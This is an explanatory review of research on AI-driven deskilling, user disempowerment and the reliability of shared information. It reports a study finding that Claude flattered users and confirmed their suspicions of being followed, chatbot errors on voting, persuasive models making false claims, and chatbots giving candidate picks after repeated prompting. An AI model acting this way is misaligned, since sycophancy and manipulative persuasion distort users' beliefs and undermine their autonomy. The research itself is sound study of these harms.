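| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
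| Control group, no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The loss was concentrated among people who asked the assistant for answers. But they chose to do that, and may have differed from the others to begin with. People who ignored the assistant did better than the control group. They can't have learned from a tool they didn't use, so they were probably already better at fractions or more motivated. The groups had done about equally well on the three opening problems, but those were easy and may not have revealed differences between them.

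If taking answers from AI weakens people's skills, an assistant that makes people ask explicitly for answers might do less harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested such an assistant on 704 adults in the United Kingdom. It explained how to approach a fraction problem and gave the full answer only on request. The researchers also told participants beforehand that a test without AI would follow.

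People who had practised with this assistant solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for those who had practised alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could not rule out a real loss. The researchers estimated that AI practice multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.80, with a plausible range from 0.42 to 1.51. The loss in Liu's second experiment would fit well inside that range, so the two results don't conflict. Participants in the two studies also used AI differently. Fewer than 40% of those who had Maier's assistant and no other intervention ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of Liu's AI group said they had used theirs mainly for answers.

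Some of Maier's participants also received a short note after each problem, written by an AI model from the record of their requests. The note described how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. These notes roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. Both effects passed preregistered one-sided tests, though the plausible range for the odds ratio for solving a test problem (0.98 to 2.33) just includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

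The people who received only the notes solved 67% of the test problems, while those who had practised without AI solved 65%. At best, then, the notes made practising with AI about as good as practising without it.

### Thinking before asking

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 university graduates logic puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. Participants did some puzzles alone, spent 20 minutes on more, then did a final set alone. During the 20 minutes, some could give up a few points to see the correct position of one object. This help came from a simulated AI that never made a mistake.

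The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose in all three groups, by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. That order fits the idea that easy help slows learning, but the difference between no help and cheap help was significant only under a lenient statistical test. The groups were equally accurate at the end, and the group that had had cheap help lagged mainly in speed.

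Wu and colleagues also measured what share of their time people spent working before they first asked for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. Again, nobody was assigned to work alone for longer, so those who did may have improved more because they liked puzzles.

When Wu and colleagues predicted performance in the final period from performance in the middle one, they overestimated how well people who had used AI help would do. An employer who sees only assisted work could make the same mistake, and might not discover it until the AI was unavailable.

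These experiments lasted about an hour at most. A 2025 field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Maier and colleagues describe, was closer to ordinary life. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in a later exam without it, and they did not notice the decline. A version that gave students guidance instead of direct answers reduced the harm.

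### Experienced doctors

Students who copy answers miss the chance to learn, but experienced people can also lose skills they have built over decades. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of such a loss. The study covered 19 Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the doctors' four clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, which they used on some days and switched off on others.

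In the three months before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged over 27 years of experience.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall in the rate, because other things changed over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and different patients may have fewer growths. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

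The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest declines. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Another reason for doubt is that, with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than before the AI arrived, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already got worse. The patients in the second period may instead have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so if the doctors were missing more growths, they were probably missing early ones.

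In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill among doctors in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed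 significantly from its first.

When they were tested, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone, which would make it closer to a lapse of attention than a lost skill. A driver used to a parking sensor may look behind less carefully on the day it breaks, then get back into the habit within a week. Budzyń and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that fits this explanation, in which doctors screening for breast cancer detected less when they expected AI support.

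The Norwegian results aren't decisive either. They exclude polyps smaller than five millimetres, so they could miss a decline in finding small ones. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill caused by using AI.

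Experienced doctors may well look less carefully when they expect AI to help them, but the evidence that they permanently lose the ability is much weaker.

### Judgement in 1.5 million conversations

A later examination may reveal an adenoma that a doctor missed, but someone who asks a chatbot whether her partner is manipulative may never learn whether the answer was right.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this kind of harm in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

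They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince her that the land is only scrub. It might lead her to put economic needs above protecting the forest, against her own values. Or she might ask it to write her public comment and send something that doesn't express her view.

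The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using a system that kept them from reading users' messages directly. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. When people checked a sample, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

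Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe types, appearing in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Severe cases in which people handed over value judgements or personal decisions were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of all use.

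Even these low rates could affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, and seldom by inventing facts. When some users described being watched or followed, Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Most users in such conversations were looking for agreement and built on it when they got it. In other conversations, Claude declared a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

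### Potential harm and actual harm

These ratings measure what a conversation could do to someone. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses the position in the patient's interest. Similarly, a man who asks Claude to write a message to his girlfriend may get exactly what he wanted to say, or he may delete the message. The transcript usually doesn't show what he values or what he did next.

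The researchers therefore also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who acted on a false belief or came back to say they regretted sending a message. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, signs that users had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then expressed regret, with remarks like "it wasn't me".

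Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot. But classification errors could make them too high. If the AI model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in every 2,000, the measured rate would be 0.05% even if there were no real cases. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise, and the study is better evidence that such cases occur than of how often they occur.

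The evidence of a rise over time comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. More people were discussing personal matters, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, users may have rated fewer conversations to report them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The researchers could not separate these explanations or determine whether new versions of Claude contributed.

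### Why users may not correct it

In the same sample, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment. They also liked conversations that seemed to have left them with false beliefs, but gave far lower ratings to those in which they had apparently acted against their values, often with signs of regret. Someone who has come to believe something false usually doesn't know it and so can't object, which makes user ratings a poor way to correct such errors.

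This matters because AI companies use people's preferences to train their assistants, often through a preference model that scores replies by how much people would favour them. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations designed to get an assistant to take over, then used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. Training with this model would therefore probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

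Two 2025 experiments cited by Liu and colleagues suggest that sycophancy affects how people think and behave. Cheng and colleagues report that sycophantic AI weakens people's intentions to help others and makes them more dependent on it. Rathje and colleagues report that it makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases their overconfidence.

### When a lost skill is lost agency

Sharma and colleagues give the example of a sailor who has satellite navigation but can no longer navigate by the stars. They don't consider the sailor disempowered, because the sailor still knows the ship's position and can sail wherever they want. In the researchers' view, losing a skill disempowers people only when they need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on their values.

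This rule is sensible, and it excludes many complaints about AI. Someone who forgets how to format a spreadsheet has not lost much control over her life. But satellite navigation is an easy case, because it doesn't influence where the navigator wants to go. Suppose the device also recommended a destination each morning, and after ten years the navigator couldn't say where they would have gone without it. They would still arrive safely every time, but they would have lost some of their agency.

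A skill also matters to agency if people need it to check the tool. A sailor can check a satellite position against the coastline, but the official in the earlier housing example has only her own sense of fairness to check against. If she loses that sense, she can no longer act on her own values, even though nobody has changed them.

The rule is of limited use for judging resilience, because situational disempowerment concerns what happens to a person in one situation, not what she could do in another. By this definition, a captain who can't navigate by the stars is fully empowered until the satellite signal fails. If no captain in the fleet can navigate by the stars, one signal failure strands all the ships at once. The skill is a reserve, like the surplus of the bank described earlier. A society might reasonably want to keep some skills that few people need on a normal day.

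A person can also lose agency without losing skill. The woman who sent her brother a chatbot's draft could have written the message herself. She lost some agency by sending the draft, but she could get it back by writing the next message herself.

Deferring to others isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues point out that children rightly rely on their parents and adults sometimes choose to let others decide for them. Patients can defer to doctors fairly safely because the profession trains doctors in ethics and expects them to respect a patient's wishes. Users of an AI assistant have less protection if the company trains it largely on what pleases people in the moment.

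Liu and colleagues go too far in describing their experiments as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mainly about whether employers and governments still need people, and someone could keep all her skills and still lose her influence. Lower persistence could speed the process up, since a worker who gives up sooner is easier to replace. But a six-point drop on fraction problems, measured minutes after practice, does not show that people are losing influence over the economy.

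### Assistants that leave people some of the work

The simplest remedy is an assistant that refuses to give answers. This helped in Bastani's school experiment, and several companies now offer a learning mode that relies on guiding questions. Maier and colleagues list two drawbacks from earlier research. Withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, and students can avoid the restriction by switching to an unrestricted assistant if one is available.

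People who received the notes could still ask the assistant for anything. They were about as likely as people who had the assistant alone to request at least one full answer, but less likely to request another on the next problem. After taking one answer, people without the notes took the next one too in about 70% of cases, compared with 56% for people with the notes.

Rewards worked less well. Maier and colleagues gave another group 10 points for solving a problem with no help or only guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they asked for the answer. The points were worth no money. This group used the assistant less but did no better on the test. They may have given up useful explanations along with the answers.

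Wu and colleagues suggest that an assistant could delay its help, offer partial hints or encourage people to make a first attempt. Their finding about time spent thinking makes this plausible, but they did not test any of these designs.

Liu and colleagues doubt that such measures will be enough. They call changes aimed at users, including assistants that teach by asking questions, "band-aids", because AI makes it tempting to hand over almost any mental task. They want developers to train assistants to support people's long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction. This would require a different measure of success, such as asking people a month later whether they were glad they had sent the message. That costs more than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a company might hesitate to act on the results if its users preferred the flattering version.

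Some uses of AI don't need a remedy. For example, an accountant who asks AI for a Polish translation probably doesn't want to learn Polish. The case for leaving people some of the work is strongest where they are still learning, or where they will later have to check the AI's output.

### Over years and inside institutions

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after taking the assistant away, so they don't know whether the loss would last until the next day. They also don't know whether repeated use would increase it or people would adjust. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately and did not follow users from one to the next, so they could miss the change that Li and colleagues imagined, in which every reply looks harmless but the user gradually stops considering other explanations.

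The colonoscopy studies followed people for longer. On average, the Norwegian doctors' final period came roughly one to two years after they started. But finding polyps is a narrow visual skill with a fairly clear standard of success. A manager deciding whom to promote, or a civil servant weighing a policy, gets much less feedback on mistakes.

An institution can also lose a skill through staff turnover, even if no individual loses it. Suppose a hospital's senior doctors all learned to read scans before AI arrived. They keep the skill but retire over the next 20 years, and their replacements have always had AI's help. A study that compared each doctor's performance over time would find no deskilling, because the older doctors never got worse and the younger ones never learned the skill in the first place. The results for less experienced doctors in Pedersen's study are only slightly reassuring,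 since each had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in a random order. To study institutions, researchers could randomise the order in which hospitals introduce an AI system, then test staff, including the newest recruits, without it every year. They would also need to include cases where the AI is wrong and see who overrules it. The assistants in the fraction and puzzle experiments were designed to be right, so those experiments can't show whether people would have noticed a mistake.

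## Does AI make shared information less reliable?

The chatbots people use every day make mistakes, unlike the assistants in those experiments. When one model answers questions for a whole country, the same mistake can reach many people.

Campaigns and governments can also use AI to persuade people or forge evidence. Because AI makes answers and documents so easy to produce, people may contribute less to shared knowledge or lose the ability to check it. These dangers need separate treatment because a more capable model would make fewer mistakes but might also be more persuasive and leave people with less reason to learn things for themselves.

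### Wrong answers about the news

In a 2025 study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and led by the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attribution, affected 31%. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated facts, affected 20%.

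An answer could count toward the 45% figure even if its facts were right but credited to the wrong broadcaster, so the figure is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini also raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants. The judges worked for broadcasters that compete with these assistants for an audience.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* notes that the study tested the free versions of the assistants, so paying customers may get better answers. The full report by the EBU and BBC found some improvement since an earlier BBC study. The companies had released newer models by July 2026, but the EBU was still citing the 2025 results that month, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

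### Wrong answers about voting

An error does more damage when someone has to act on the answer by a fixed date. American voting rules are hard for chatbots to get right because, as States United's *AI and Elections* explains, registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places vary by state, county and precinct and change with every election. A chatbot that relies on a page from the wrong year can give a fluent answer that makes a voter miss the deadline.

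Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In the October results, about 14% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and about 6% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny summarised them in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

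Error rates varied widely between chatbots. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. For one congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, which lets other software send questions to Claude, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the web and found them comparable. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because most voters would use the website or app, and the nonprofit's own comparison doesn't fully settle the matter. But the objection applies only to Claude, and Copilot's error rate was nearly as high.

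Other tests from 2026 produced very different numbers. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). CyberScoop describes follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which two models made no factual errors. But 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete, and fewer than 40% of answers linked to a state election website.

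Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions and in what counts as a failure. A list that omits two candidates contains no false statement, but a voter who relies on it may never hear of the person she would have chosen. Michael Pomante, a researcher at States United, says that AI platforms are improving but often rely on crowdsourced websites rather than official ones.

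British results are mixed too. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as asylum support. The more common faults were old figures presented as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied across the whole country.

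### What people would have read instead

A chatbot that is wrong 14% of the time makes people worse informed only if they would otherwise have found more accurate information. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, August 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge such false claims.

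The best evidence on what people learn from chatbots comes from *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which presents a survey and a series of randomised trials with 2,858 people in total. Researching political issues with a chatbot made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as searching the internet themselves. The survey suggested that around 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot in the week before the 2024 election for information relevant to their choice.

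These trials are strong evidence against the claim that chatbots are making the public ignorant. But they covered broad issues that have been written about extensively, so they don't show that a chatbot can give the correct deadline for postal ballots in a particular county.

Chatbots' mistakes are also harder for other people to correct. When a newspaper prints the wrong deadline, thousands of readers see it and someone usually complains. A chatbot gives the wrong deadline in private, perhaps in different words each time, and an election official may never find out. The same model can make mistakes in several places at once. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that language models have become a primary tool for fact-checking and moderating social media posts, and that journalists and election officials increasingly use them for research.

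People may cause some chatbot errors on purpose. NPR reports that political campaigns have begun writing web pages for chatbots to repeat. In the midterm study, questions based on an opponent's criticisms of a candidate generally led the chatbots to less trustworthy sources.

### Persuasion by conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. On average across conditions, people moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation.

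A conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points.

Using personal information to tailor the AI's arguments added less than half a point to their effect here, though many people fear that AI will target voters this way. Asking the model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped more, increasing the effect from 8.3 points under a plain instruction to be persuasive to 10.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then used it to choose replies for a small, freely available model. The small model's effect grew from about 6 points to 9, enough to match a version of GPT-4o, and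 a group with little money could use the same method.

The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. When the researchers asked the more persuasive of two GPT-4o versions to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (nearly 30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

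The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

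In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), including Rand, tested the same approach on real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while likely Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump model moved about 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. These effects were larger than those of typical video adverts, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

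Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary described by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that this can happen even when a model has explicit instructions to be truthful, because its knowledge is uneven.

AI may already be more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts.

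Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign can't easily get millions of voters to spend nine minutes arguing with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues call this difficulty a critical bottleneck and doubt that many people would have such conversations voluntarily. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can change political opinions, but they don't show that it has changed the outcome of an election.

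A company that already has hundreds of millions of users would face less of an obstacle, because it could slightly tilt its assistant's answers about politics without recruiting anyone. Anthropic found that only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 asked whom or what to vote for. But political questions include much more than requests for a recommendation, and an assistant could influence someone's vote while explaining a tax policy.

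A chatbot's refusal to endorse candidates is a weak safeguard. NPR posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to support. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a claim that the voter was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. OpenAI replied that NPR had deliberately sought this response and that the test did not reflect ordinary use.

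### Forged and genuine evidence

Before the 2024 elections, many people worried about synthetic media, meaning AI-generated images, audio and video that resemble real recordings. Kapoor and Narayanan, who developed the normal-technology view, examined 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine WIRED. Half showed no intent to deceive. Some candidates, for instance, had used AI to translate their own speeches. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that those who did mean to deceive could usually have achieved much the same effect at little cost with ordinary editing or a misleading caption.

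A collection of known cases leaves out forgeries that nobody detected, and video tools have improved since. But the finding fits an argument by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They pointed out that the internet already contained far more falsehood than anyone could read. Most people see little of it, and those who consume a lot usually seek it out because it fits what they already believe. Making falsehood easier to produce changes little unless more people want it or platforms show it to more people.

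This is a good reason not to measure the danger by counting fakes. It is less reassuring about chatbots, because someone who asks one for a registration deadline wants the truth and will probably believe a wrong answer. It also applies less to targeted forgeries, such as a clone of a daughter's voice or a false report that moves a share price before anyone can check it.

People may also come to doubt things that are true. Guilty people can benefit from this doubt, and researchers call that benefit the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it on more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of real political scandals and then read the politician's response. Politicians who falsely dismissed the story as misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing or apologised. This tactic worked when people had read about the scandal but not when they had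 watched a video of it.

The researchers ran those experiments before convincing AI video was common. If viewers now assume that any embarrassing recording might be fake, video may no longer protect the truth as it did then. That would be a serious loss, but nobody has yet shown it on a large scale. Trust in news was 37% in 2026, the lowest since 2015, according to a Reuters Institute figure cited by Advanced Television. The figure doesn't measure how much of the decline is due to AI, and trust in news is different from trust in recordings.

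### AI that corrects false beliefs

AI can also make people better informed by quickly producing relevant facts. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain it and the evidence for it. An OpenAI model then answered each person's points over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims and judged none of them false.

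This result is encouraging because many psychologists had thought such beliefs almost immune to evidence. The main difference from the Claude conversations involving distorted beliefs is that Costello's team told the model to argue against the user's theory, whereas Claude had confirmed users' suspicions. AI can use the same ability to challenge a belief or confirm it, so much depends on the instructions and incentives of whoever runs the system.

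### Fewer people sharing what they learn

Even a good answer from a chatbot may reduce shared information if the person would otherwise have asked in public. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers post and answer questions, leaving a record that anyone can search. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a study of the site by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. The study found that activity fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to similar sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted.

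The comparison makes it likely that ChatGPT caused much of the fall. It is harder to say whether knowledge was lost, because many of the missing questions may have been simple ones that someone had already answered. Kallel and El Louadi also note that the same reasoning may now take place in private chats and company documents. If so, a student or a rival firm could no longer read it.

AI developers have a related problem, because they train their models on text that people publish. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse, a process they called model collapse. Rare material disappears from the output first. Suppose each of 1,000 documents that a model generates has a one in 1,000 chance of mentioning some rare disease. There is a 37% chance that none will mention it, in which case a new model trained only on those documents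 would have no information about it.

Developers don't have to train models this way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that performance did not collapse when each new model was trained on the original human data as well as the accumulated machine-written text. Developers can also filter out poor material. The risk of model collapse is therefore a good reason to preserve human writing, but it gives little reason to expect that training on machine-written text will ruin AI systems.

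A milder loss of variety may already be happening among people. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), writers who received story ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. If scientists or policy advisers all began with the same suggestions, they could overlook the same alternatives.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, offers some theoretical support for this. In its model, people learn less well about at least one subject when a single global AI system that pools everybody's beliefs replaces several that each draw on local or specialised information.

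### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask whether very good AI advice could eventually destroy the knowledge that makes it useful. In their mathematical model, they assume that a good decision requires general knowledge, which is the same for everyone, and knowledge of the particular case, which is worth nothing without general knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to understand a disease as well as know the patient's symptoms.

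People acquire both kinds of knowledge by making an effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and also learns something that could help others. But her contribution to general knowledge is too small to benefit her, so she considers only her own system when deciding how hard to work. In the basic version of the model, an AI that gives her good advice about her system adds nothing to general knowledge and leaves her with less reason to make an effort.

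General knowledge also goes out of date as new diseases and technologies appear. Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by its precision, X, which is one divided by the variance of people's best estimate. From one period to the next, it changes like this:

1 / (next X) = 1 / (X + C) + D

C is what people's combined efforts add, and D is how much the world changes. Suppose X is 2, C is 2 and D is 0.25. The right-hand side is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so X stays at 2. If AI leads people to halve their effort, C drops to 1 and X first falls to about 1.7. If C then stayed at 1, X would eventually settle near 1.6. In the model, X falls further because effort brings less benefit when general knowledge is poor, so people reduce their effort even more.

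Whether this reinforcing feedback ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when it benefits them less. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, and its critical value in the model is 4. At that value, a 10% fall in the benefit of extra effort reduces effort by about a third.

The threshold of 4 comes from how effort changes when very little knowledge is left. Keeping a small stock of knowledge X from shrinking takes effort proportional to X². The benefit of effort is proportional to the square root of X, so if effort responds to its benefit with elasticity ε, the effort people make is proportional to X raised to the power ε/2. If ε is greater than 4, that power is greater than 2, so as X shrinks, people's effort falls faster than the effort needed to maintain the stock, and the remaining knowledge is eventually lost.

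When the elasticity is below 4, some general knowledge survives, though more accurate AI leaves less of it. When it is above 4, a society can keep a high level of general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point, but loses all of it if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses no matter how much the society started with. In both cases, more accurate AI makes people better off at first but eventually makes them worse off.

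### How far to trust the model

Kallel and El Louadi's most important criticism is that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. It probably differs between professions. Medical schools require years of study however good AI becomes, so doctors' effort may fall only slightly, whereas a hobbyist programmer can stop learning. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they find, which would stop the mechanism from working if many people did this.

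Another doubtful assumption is that AI contributes no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues mention its role in designing new proteins, and AI now contributes directly to mathematics and science. When they extend the model to let AI generate new data, some general knowledge survives permanently, but the other results still hold as long as AI data is not a perfect substitute for human effort. That condition seems less likely to hold as AI takes over more research.

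Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that each generation in the model is identical and disappears before the next arrives. Real experts work beside their successors for decades and teach them things the successors would not have looked up. This teaching could slow a collapse considerably, but it would help less if the experts retired before anyone had learned from them, as with the hospital's senior doctors.

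The model's weakest assumption may be that case-specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. A patient who takes the right pill recovers whether or not she understands the disease. She still needs general knowledge to judge whether the advice is sound, and someone has to keep that knowledge up to date, but this is a smaller role than it has in the model. The paper is best read as a precise account of how private benefits could add up to a public loss, not as evidence that such a loss is likely.

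### More papers than anyone can check

Knowledge also depends on people who check it, and AI has made documents much easier to write than to judge. The clearest recent example is arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Its moderators decide whether each submission is suitable. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026.

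On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose about 4% from September to October, reaching 42,152, according to Times Higher Education.

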